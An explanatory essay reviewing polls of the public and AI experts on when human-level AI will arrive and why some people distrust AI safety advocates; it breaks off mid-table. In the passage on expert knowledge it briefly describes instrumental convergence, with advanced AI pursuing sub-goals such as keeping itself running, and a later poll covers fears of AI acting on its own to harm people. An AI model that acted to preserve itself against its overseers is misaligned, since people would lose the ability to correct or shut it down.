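# Public doubt about machine intelligence and the credibility of AI safety advocates

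## What outsiders doubt, and whom the doubt affects

For decades, many people outside the field of artificial intelligence (AI) have regarded human-level AI as science fiction. This doubt affects the small number of people and organisations who have spent the same decades warning that such AI could do severe harm. Someone who thinks human-level AI is imaginary has little reason to consider a warning from these AI safety advocates, and some reason to think less of them for giving it. But the doubt was never uniform. The public has sometimes expected human-level AI sooner than experts did, and by autumn 2026 most Americans in opinion polls were worried about AI threatening human survival.

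The idea of a machine with human-level intelligence is as old as the field of AI. In 1955 the computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Promises of human-level AI within a few decades soon followed, and so did disappointment. By the time Müller and Bostrom polled experts in 2012 and 2013, most researchers worked on specific engineering problems and only a small minority still pursued general AI directly. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they observed that some people worried about what lay ahead, while others ignored the matter or considered it science fiction.

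### What the terms mean

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Surveys vary the wording. Müller and Bostrom, who coined the term, set a lower bar: a machine able to do the work of most professions "at least as well as a typical human". They had a reason for coining it that bears on credibility. Phrases such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" were already in circulation, and they feared that using them would associate the questionnaire with certain groups or opinions. (One expert wrote back anyway, to object that they could not say what a typical human is.)

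Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most mental work, but definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and its human authors checked, lists eight. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI by performance on "most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with a well-educated adult, using tests that psychologists give to people. On its scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the comparison with people because it holds that human cognition is not general.

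Two people may agree on every fact about AI systems and still disagree about whether AGI exists, because they define it differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) examines a claim that AGI has already arrived and finds that the AI systems of 2025 fail the well-educated-adult test. They knew a great deal, but the test requires parity on every ability, and their long-term memory was poor.

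Researchers and outsiders may also be dating different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when people use it widely and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. American factories took two to four decades after adopting electricity to show productivity gains across whole sectors, although software spreads much faster than wiring. Outsiders mostly see the products and their effects, so even an accurate forecast about capability can look wrong to them for years.

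Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than any human in almost every field. One proposed route is for a machine of roughly human ability to design a better one, which then designs a better one still. A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive, usually the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance it will have arrived. A person with a timeline of 2060 may therefore still see a serious chance of arrival within ten years. Existential risk means a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

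### What AI systems can do in December 2026

Older doubts about machine intelligence need to be judged against what current systems can do. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within a day. Earlier that month, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. In software, *I underestimated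 AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described one Claude model that succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a human engineer five hours, and a successor, released two and a half months later, that did the same at tasks of roughly twelve hours. AI also speeds up AI research. The testing nonprofit METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The models' judgement lags behind their other abilities. For METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains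 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Computers have now done original mathematics, so the claim that they never would was wrong. It is still true that no machine does every job better and more cheaply than people. Whether skill at mathematics carries over to messier work is an open question, and Williams accepts that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

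### Three doubts that people run together

Someone who says they do not "believe in" dangerous machines may mean that intelligent machines will not come soon, that they will do no great harm if they come, or that the people warning about them are confused, self-interested or a little mad.

Three members of a parliamentary committee might respond differently to an expert witness who warns about AI. The first thinks intelligent machines are a century away, but she agrees that they would be dangerous and found the witness careful. The second expects them within ten years and liked the witness, but supposes that engineers will switch off any that misbehave. The third expects them soon and fears them, but trusts nothing the witness says, because the witness's employer sells AI.

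Real respondents mix the doubts too. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI specialists, defining AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 43% that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks. Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks. Since 42% and 77% add up to 119%, at least 19% must have agreed both that AGI is too distant to worry about and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though some may have been thinking of catastrophes not caused by AGI. Only about one in ten of the people Field invited replied, so the percentages are a poor guide to the profession, but the overlap shows that some specialists hold both views.

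A listener who doubts that machine intelligence will arrive soon can reasonably come to doubt the people who warn about it. Suppose he gives even odds that an unfamiliar speaker is a careful judge of evidence. Because he is sure that the machines are far off, he thinks a careful judge would issue such a warning one time in twenty, and a crank one time in two. After hearing the warning, he should put the chance that the speaker is careful at 1 in 11. The whole drop comes from his prior opinion about arrival, and he has learned nothing about the speaker's arguments. He will then discount whatever the speaker tells him next, including evidence that the machines are closer than he thought. If he later changes his mind about arrival, he should restore some of the speaker's credibility.

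People can also doubt AI safety advocates without holding any view on when advanced AI will arrive. Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which classifies the reasons people give for rejecting the warnings, lists names that critics have called safety researchers, including "megalomaniacal", "alchemists" and "AI weenies".

### Who the outsiders are

An outsider is anyone who judges claims about AI without working on it. Most outsiders are members of the public, who lose nothing by holding an opinion and seldom have to act on it except by voting. Politicians do have to act, and must also guess what voters will find ridiculous, so a minister who privately accepts the arguments may still keep quiet. Journalists decide whom to quote and whether to put a picture of a film robot above the article. Donors choose an organisation as well as a cause, so they have good reason to look hard at how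 the organisation is run. Academics in other fields referee papers and sit on hiring and grant committees, and a young researcher can lose interest in a subject that these academics consider silly.

AI researchers who do not work on safety are a borderline case. They know how the systems work, and other outsiders reasonably treat them as the experts, but they may know little about the arguments for danger. Field asked AI specialists about "instrumental convergence", a basic idea in the safety literature. It is the claim that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. The paper's figures conflict. According to the abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of the idea, but in the detailed results 63% had at most heard the name. On either figure, most of these specialists could not have explained it.

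The respondents who knew least about such ideas were also the least worried, and Field infers that any effort to persuade them should start with clearer explanation. Field may be right, but these respondents may instead have read little about the ideas because they found them unconvincing. The safety researchers in the sample, a small group recruited mostly through a single fellowship, for their part knew somewhat less than their colleagues about standard machine learning.

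### Who gives the warnings

The oldest advocacy groups are small nonprofits. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It relied on donations, so how much it could do depended on its standing with donors. Yudkowsky's views have not softened. Williams quotes him comparing the Riemann proof to a private company's announcement that it had made a million tons of enriched uranium.

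University centres took up the same questions, and their affiliation made the subject more respectable than a small nonprofit could. The best known was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom directed from 2005 until the university closed it in 2024. Cambridge has the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

Campaign groups try to change laws and public opinion directly. PauseAI organises protests calling for a halt to training the most powerful AI systems, and the Future of Life Institute collects signatures for open letters.

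Doubt also affects AI companies that warn about their own products. Sarma and colleagues describe frameworks published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, under which stricter safety measures apply once a model shows specified dangerous capabilities. Outsiders can take a company's warning as an admission against its own interest or as an advertisement for the product's power, and they have trouble checking which it is. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors.

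Doubt therefore affects these groups differently. A nonprofit that warned in 2005 about machines nobody had built faced doubt that they would arrive, and had no product to show in reply. An AI company in 2026 can show the product, but it has to defend its motives.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Survey answers are an imperfect guide to what people believe and a much worse guide to what they would do. According to Sarma and colleagues, changing how a question is framed can shift experts' timelines by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. Results also depend on who replies. Müller and Bostrom received replies from 65% of the people at AGI conferences they had hosted or organised, but from 10% of a Greek association of AI researchers.

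The record of past predictions can show whether forecasters as a group have tended to predict dates that were too early or too late. It cannot settle whether current AGI forecasts are right, because nobody has a track record on the arrival of AGI, and skill at forecasting next year's events may not carry over to an unprecedented one. Studies of fiction and news coverage show what audiences saw, but researchers need separate evidence to show that audiences believed it or that a film is why they laugh at a warning.

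Philosophical argument can establish whether dismissing a strange claim on sight is reasonable, but not how often people do it. Experiments come closest to identifying causes. Field, for instance, randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages, three with warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary magazine article on AI, and asked how much they agreed with the same statements before and after reading. This design can isolate a text's effect on a reader within minutes, but it doesn't measure effects over the following month or on people who would never have opened the survey.

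Unlike the other methods, documented cases provide a named donor or official, a date, a sum of money, and the reasons that person gave at the time. They are also the easiest evidence to read too much into, because a donor who ignores an appeal leaves no record.

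## What surveys of the public find

In polls that asked for dates, the public has mostly expected human-level AI sooner than AI researchers do, which suggests that most people don't consider it science fiction.

### When the public expects human-level AI

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how likely it was that high-level machine intelligence would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. Their chapter on these forecasts, *High-level machine intelligence*, defines the term as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each. The median respondent put the chance at 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Zhang and Dafoe published the results in January 2019 through the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute.

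Zhang and Dafoe used the same method as a 2016 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues so that they could compare these answers with the researchers'. They fitted a curve through each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. That year was 2026 for the public and 2061 for the researchers.

Few respondents ruled out the machines, and three-quarters gave at least a 70% chance that they would exist by 2068. The 195 respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering were more cautious about the long run, with a median estimate of 73% for 2068, but their median for 2028 was still 50%.

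The public was asked about machines that could beat the median human at almost all tasks, while the researchers Grace surveyed were asked about machines better than all humans at all tasks, which is much harder. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this difference could explain a gap of 35 years. They wrote that Americans in a 2017 pilot survey had given similar answers under the researchers' definition. But the pilot wording they print concerns computers with the intelligence of "an average human being", which is very different from the researchers' definition, so the pilot doesn't establish whether the difference in definitions explains the gap.

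A survey by Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, is more helpful here because it used the same wording for experts and non-experts. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) used Müller and Bostrom's less demanding definition of high-level machine intelligence, which is typical human performance in most professions. Walsh surveyed 200 authors from AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of The Conversation, a news site written by academics. Even with the same definition, the median reader gave a 50% chance by 2039, more than two decades earlier than the median AI expert (2061) and the median robotics expert (2065).

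The readers Walsh surveyed were unrepresentative of the public. Eighty-five percent had a degree, and they reached the survey through an article about a program that had just beaten top poker players. The article also discussed a well-known estimate of how many jobs machines could take over. Reading it probably inclined them to expect a lot from AI.

Walsh concluded that the public expected too much of AI too soon, which does not fit well with the complaint that outsiders dismiss machine intelligence. He called for more effort in "managing the public's expectation", partly because AI had lost funding before when progress fell short of public hopes.

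The dates became earlier still after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) surveyed 1,099 American adults for the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that runs the recurring Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The median respondent expected AGI in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. The researchers excluded everyone who answered "never" from these medians, so the figures overstate how soon the public as a whole expected these developments.

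In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave 2,000 American adults short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. The institute campaigns for limits on such systems and chose its own wording, but its result is close to that of the earlier AIMS survey.

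### Why an early date may not be a settled belief

Few people outside AI have ever needed to predict when superintelligence will arrive, so many presumably guess when a pollster asks. Answers to the AIMS survey suggest as much. Respondents put AGI three years before human-level AI, although many researchers use the two terms for much the same thing, and they put superintelligence in the same year as human-level AI. Someone could consistently hold these views by expecting machines to become general before they match human intelligence, and then to improve very fast. It seems likelier that most respondents were unfamiliar with the three terms and guessed at each.

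The layout of a question can also produce an early date by itself. Suppose someone has no opinion about when the machines in Zhang and Dafoe's survey will arrive. She answers 50% for the 10-year question because she doesn't know. Arrival can't be less likely over a longer period, so she answers 70% for 20 years and 90% for 50 years. Those answers are almost exactly the survey's medians, and they imply a timeline of ten years even though she has none in mind. If the shortest period offered had been 30 years, her answers would have implied a timeline of 30 years.

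This explanation is a conjecture, but Walsh's results fit it. He fixed the probabilities and let people choose the years from a list that ran from 2025 to "never", and his non-experts' forecasts were 13 years later than Zhang and Dafoe's. His sample and definition also differed, so the layout may not explain the whole gap. The public's tendency to give early dates also seems to disappear when the questions become concrete. In a Forecasting Research Institute panel summarised in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the public usually expected slower progress on specific milestones than experts did.

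Some respondents may have given early dates because they took the definition loosely. Zhang and Dafoe illustrated their HLMI with the common-sense questions that a travel agent asks, and respondents who remembered that example but forgot "almost all tasks" would have pictured a fairly modest machine. The AIMS researchers supplied no definitions because they wanted to record what the words meant to the public. Experienced forecasters have similar trouble. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* points out that in December 2023, separate forecasts on Metaculus, a site where volunteers predict future events, together implied that superintelligence would arrive four years before AGI. Still, vague terms cannot fully explain the early dates, since the Future of Life Institute described its terms and got early dates anyway.

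Other respondents may think that machines with general intelligence already exist. The evidence is indirect because it concerns sentience, the capacity to have feelings, and a machine could be intelligent without it. Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that in 2023, 10% of Americans said ChatGPT was sentient and another 37% were not sure. People who think a chatbot may have feelings can easily believe that it has general intelligence, and "two years" is then a cautious answer.

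Estimates of how many people hold such beliefs depend on how survey respondents are recruited. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) compare answers to the same questions, asked in late 2024, from a nationally representative sample and a sample from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. In the representative sample, 17% thought sentient AI already existed, compared with 11% on Prolific. Prolific respondents had far more experience of AI (64% had talked with one, compared with 29% of the representative sample) and saw less risk from it. Adjusting for age, income, politics and familiarity with AI did not reliably close the gaps, so researchers who rely on such websites can't easily correct for them.

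These surveys are therefore poor evidence that Americans firmly expect human-level AI within a few years, but much better evidence that most of them don't find the idea absurd. Even someone improvising an answer will not say 54% about something he considers impossible. The public also doesn't seem to think the subject is overblown. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at the Pew Research Center, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that only 21% of American adults thought people were making AI a bigger deal than it really is, while 36% thought people were making it a smaller deal than it is.

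### Why some people reject the warning

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that many prominent researchers signed. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", and put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

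Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample whether they agreed with the statement, and to explain their answers in their own words. In this sample, 31.2% disagreed. Researchers sorted their explanations by theme, and *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports how often each theme came up. The right-hand column below shows those figures multiplied by 31.2%, which gives each objection's share of the whole sample.

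| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Share of everyone surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 7% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 7% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% | 2% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | 1% |

Only about ten people in the survey dismissed the danger as science fiction. One of them supposed that the worriers "watch a little too many sci fi movies". Others denied that AI would cause extinction or thought it incapable of serious harm. Together, these three groups make up at most 31% of those who disagreed, or about one in ten of everyone surveyed, since some people may have given more than one of these reasons.

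The true figure for people who dismiss the warning as science fiction is probably somewhat higher. One respondent who wrote of "catastrophic fairy tales without scientific basis" appears under control, because the same comment says that people program AI. People may also hide a reason that sounds rude, or not realise that an old film has influenced their judgement. The statement's wording also more or less prompts the most common objection, because it names pandemics and nuclear war. Many people replied that AI was less serious than either ("It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote). Some of them might have accepted a warning about AI that made no comparison.

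The people who answered "not yet" come closest to doubting the arrival of machine intelligence. One complained that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not take down text messages reliably. Another remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Rethink Priorities noticed that many of these respondents treated the weakness of present systems as enough reason not to worry now. That argument needs further premises, such as that AI will improve slowly or that governments will have time to react once it becomes dangerous. The respondents may have believed such things, but they rarely said so.

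Among those who disagreed, the largest group ranked this danger below others, and younger people did so more often than older people (43% against 28%). Few of those who disagreed said that intelligent machines were impossible, so an advocate who argues that superintelligence is possible does not address most of their objections.

### How concern has changed since 2023

Our World in Data notes that long-running opinion data on AI is rare because most pollsters ask a question only once. Three organisations have repeated their questions. YouGov asks Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, and Gallup, with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good.

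| Year | YouGov: very or somewhat concerned about the end of the human race | Pew: more concerned than excited | Gallup: more harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 37% | – |
| 2022 | – | 38% | – |
| 2023 | 46% | 52% | 40% |
| 2024 | 36% | 51% | – |
| 2025 | 37% | 50% | 31% |
| 2026 | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives | 52% | 39% |

Pew Research Center's (2026) figures rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, and hardly moved afterwards. Worry about extinction was less steady. In April 2023, YouGov found 19% of Americans very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. By the end of 2024 the combined share had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*, and in March 2025 it was 37%. Later that year YouGov reported that the share was growing again. Answers to Gallup's (2026) harm question fell and recovered in much the same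 way, so the dip is less likely to be an accident of one pollster's samples.

In early 2025, public alarm appeared to be fading, two years after the first burst of publicity. More than a third of adults were still worried about the end of the human race, though, and advocates could have argued that this was a large share for a danger nobody has yet experienced.

A political divide over AI risk opened between 2023 and September 2026. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the shares were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The same month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. If the divide lasts, people may start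 to judge a warning about AI by the speaker's politics.

Other polls that autumn found that majorities were worried about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though they wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In October, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In the 2023 AIMS survey, the figure for a similar question was 49%.

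The gap between the highest of these numbers and the lowest of the earlier ones is not reliable evidence of a trend. In September 2026 about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). YouGov's figures for liberals and conservatives that month are both lower. Unless moderates were far more worried than either group, much of the gap between 73% and YouGov's result comes from wording or sampling. When the AIMS researchers repeated YouGov's question in mid-2023, inside a long survey about AI, they got 52%, six points more than YouGov had a few months before. Part of that increase may be a real change, and part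 may come from answering dozens of questions about AI in a row.

Worry is growing outside the United States as well. In September 2026, after a week of public warnings about AI, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a rise in Britain. The polling company Ipsos made the widest comparison, surveying 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. Stanford HAI reports that 52% said AI products made them nervous, and 59% said the products had more benefits than drawbacks.

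The Ipsos results also show that people can expect a great deal from AI without fearing it. In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more than 80% of respondents thought AI would profoundly change their lives within three to five years, and people there were more excited than nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. Advocates who persuade people that powerful AI is close therefore do not, by that argument alone, persuade them that it is dangerous.

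### Agreeing that a risk exists and ranking it as urgent

People can believe that AI may end humanity without treating it as a priority. The clearest evidence comes from a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, reported by Jain (2026) in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely and did not put AI in their top two.

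Those figures suggest that voters who expected AI to wipe out humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to treat AI as a leading issue. If 27% of voters expected extinction and 25% expected it without ranking AI highly, then about 2% did both, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. The other 4% who ranked AI highly came from the 73% who did not think extinction likely, or between 5% and 6% of that group. These numbers are rough because of rounding. The voters who ranked AI highly may mostly have been thinking about jobs.

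One explanation is that people who say extinction is "likely" don't mean it. They may be expressing a general dislike of AI companies, or picking the answer that sounds responsible. Another is that they mean it but think of it as far off. A voter can consider extinction likely over two centuries and still care more about this year's rent. A third is that they don't think voting could do anything about it. Jain's title favours indifference, but the results are consistent with all three explanations. A question that allows only two issues can also understate concern about AI, because someone who worries most about prices and health care can't choose AI even if it comes third.

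In April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other potential causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did. In August 2025, it let people choose up to three causes they thought most likely, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic, according to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The respondents who told Rethink Priorities that other problems were more pressing, many of whom named climate change, held a common view.

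People seem willing to support action that requires nothing of them at the time. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 69% supported a six-month pause on AI development and 63% supported a ban on AGI smarter than humans. A politician who looked only at those answers would expect to gain votes by restricting AI, but Jain's poll suggests that few voters would notice. This may help explain why advocates can have majority support in polls and still have trouble getting a meeting with politicians.

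## What surveys of experts find, and how the two groups compare

Pollsters have surveyed AI specialists since at least 2009, and the specialists have usually expected human-level AI this century. They agree on little else, and changing the question can shift their answers by decades.

### Expert polls from 2012 to 2023

Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied (31%). The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, using the easier definition, which required only typical human performance in most professions. People at AGI conferences sent 72 of the replies. They presumably liked the idea of general AI more than most researchers did, but this seems to have had a limited effect on the results. Their median date was 2040, compared with 2050 for the 29 respondents from a list of the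 100 most cited AI researchers.

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, doubted that the sample represented the field. In *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (2016), he reported a poll of fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Of the 193 fellows asked when they expected superintelligence, 80 replied (41%). None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never". Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that 92.5% of the fellows considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

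Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, but his title was about whether it was dangerous. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", although he was one of the best-known people warning about the danger. The two polls also hardly conflict on timing. Twenty-five years from 2016 is 2041, a year after Müller and Bostrom's median for typical human performance, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. The clearest sign of doubt in Etzioni's poll is that a quarter of the fellows answered "never".

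Katja Grace and her colleagues run the longest series of such surveys, inviting researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences. In 2016, 352 replied (21% of those invited), followed by 738 in 2022 (17%) and 2,778 in 2023 (15%). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the two later rounds. In both, the researchers used the stricter definition of HLMI, which covers every task. They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider only whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone used them for it.

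In 2022 the researchers surveyed gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2060, only a year earlier than in 2016. Fourteen months later, after the release of ChatGPT, the date had moved to 2047. The 2023 survey added researchers who had published at other conferences and in a journal, but those who had published at the two original conferences held much the same opinions as everyone else, so the change of sample probably doesn't explain the 13-year shift.

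### One survey with two dates

Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 researchers the HLMI question in 2023. They instead asked 774 randomly chosen researchers when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and that group gave a 50% chance by 2116.

| Year of survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
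|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply too. Yet the two dates are 69 years apart, and the gap was wider in 2016 and 2022.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. They point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without a major disruption. Before answering the occupations question, respondents also gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that they thought machines would take over last. Someone who has just thought about why a machine couldn't be a midwife may well give a later date than someone who has been thinking about "tasks" in the abstract.

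The layout of the question also affected researchers' answers. Half saw fixed years and gave a probability for each, and the other half saw fixed probabilities and gave a year for each. The first group put HLMI 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. Zhang and Dafoe showed the public fixed years, so if that layout leads to later dates, as it did for researchers, it cannot explain why the public's date was so early. Comparing the public only with researchers who saw fixed years would probably have widened the gap. The layout may affect people differently if they have never thought about the subject, but nobody seems to have tested that.

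Expert estimates of when human-level AI will arrive therefore depend on the question asked. An AI safety advocate who says that experts expect it by 2047 and a sceptic who says that they expect it in the next century can both be quoting the same survey accurately. Even careful reviewers mix up the definitions. When Sarma and colleagues report the 69-year gap, they give Müller and Bostrom's easier definition of HLMI instead of the one the researchers saw.

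The researchers' answers to the two questions were closer for the near future. They gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037, a gap of ten years. Those dates may matter more than the medians to someone deciding whether to prepare.

### The LEAP panel in 2026

The best recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute surveys about once a month. Its experts include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. About 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions, as do about 60 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts of world events.

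The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform an employee at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. (In a footnote, the institute describes the standard differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.)

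The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists and, if that happened, in what year they would do so. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier year of 2047.

The year 2050 applies only if the panel eventually agrees. After allowing for the one-in-five chance that it never does, the experts' figures imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These numbers are approximate because medians do not multiply exactly. The median expert would then reach even odds in the late 2050s. That is later than the 2047 date that researchers gave in 2023 for machines that can do every task, including physical ones, even though LEAP's bar is lower in most respects and AI had advanced a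 good deal in the meantime. Part of the difference may be because many of LEAP's experts do not build AI.

The wording about agreement may also account for some of it. A panellist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks her colleagues will argue about the definition for another six years should answer 2046. Questions of this kind have also misled readers before. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios, then reported those shares as the chances of the scenarios. The two are different, because someone who is sure that 30% of the panel will choose rapid progress is also sure that rapid progress will not win a majority. A blogger who writes as titotal explained the error, and the institute revised its report. The AGI question avoids that error because it asks directly for the probability of a majority.

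Two reports from November suggest that experts may have changed their minds since May, so a median from the spring may already be out of date. LEAP's panellists answered about six months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the next two waves, which ended in July, did not produce a new AGI date. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The same month, Sandle (2026) described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of the researchers in Grace's survey said that slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future. The questions and samples differ too much to establish a trend.

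People who work on policy may expect AGI sooner than LEAP's experts do. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, began surveying 111 national security practitioners and policymakers on 30 April 2026, 93% of whom had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that most expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon after. The respondents' timelines are closer to the American public's than to those of LEAP's experts.

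### Where the public and the experts differ

A fair comparison requires asking both groups the same questions. LEAP does this, as did Pew Research Center in 2024, when it surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 US-based AI experts for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The LEAP rows below come from its eighth and ninth waves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran in May and June 2026.

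| Question | Experts | Public | Asked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours? | 2030 | 2037 | Forecasting Research Institute |
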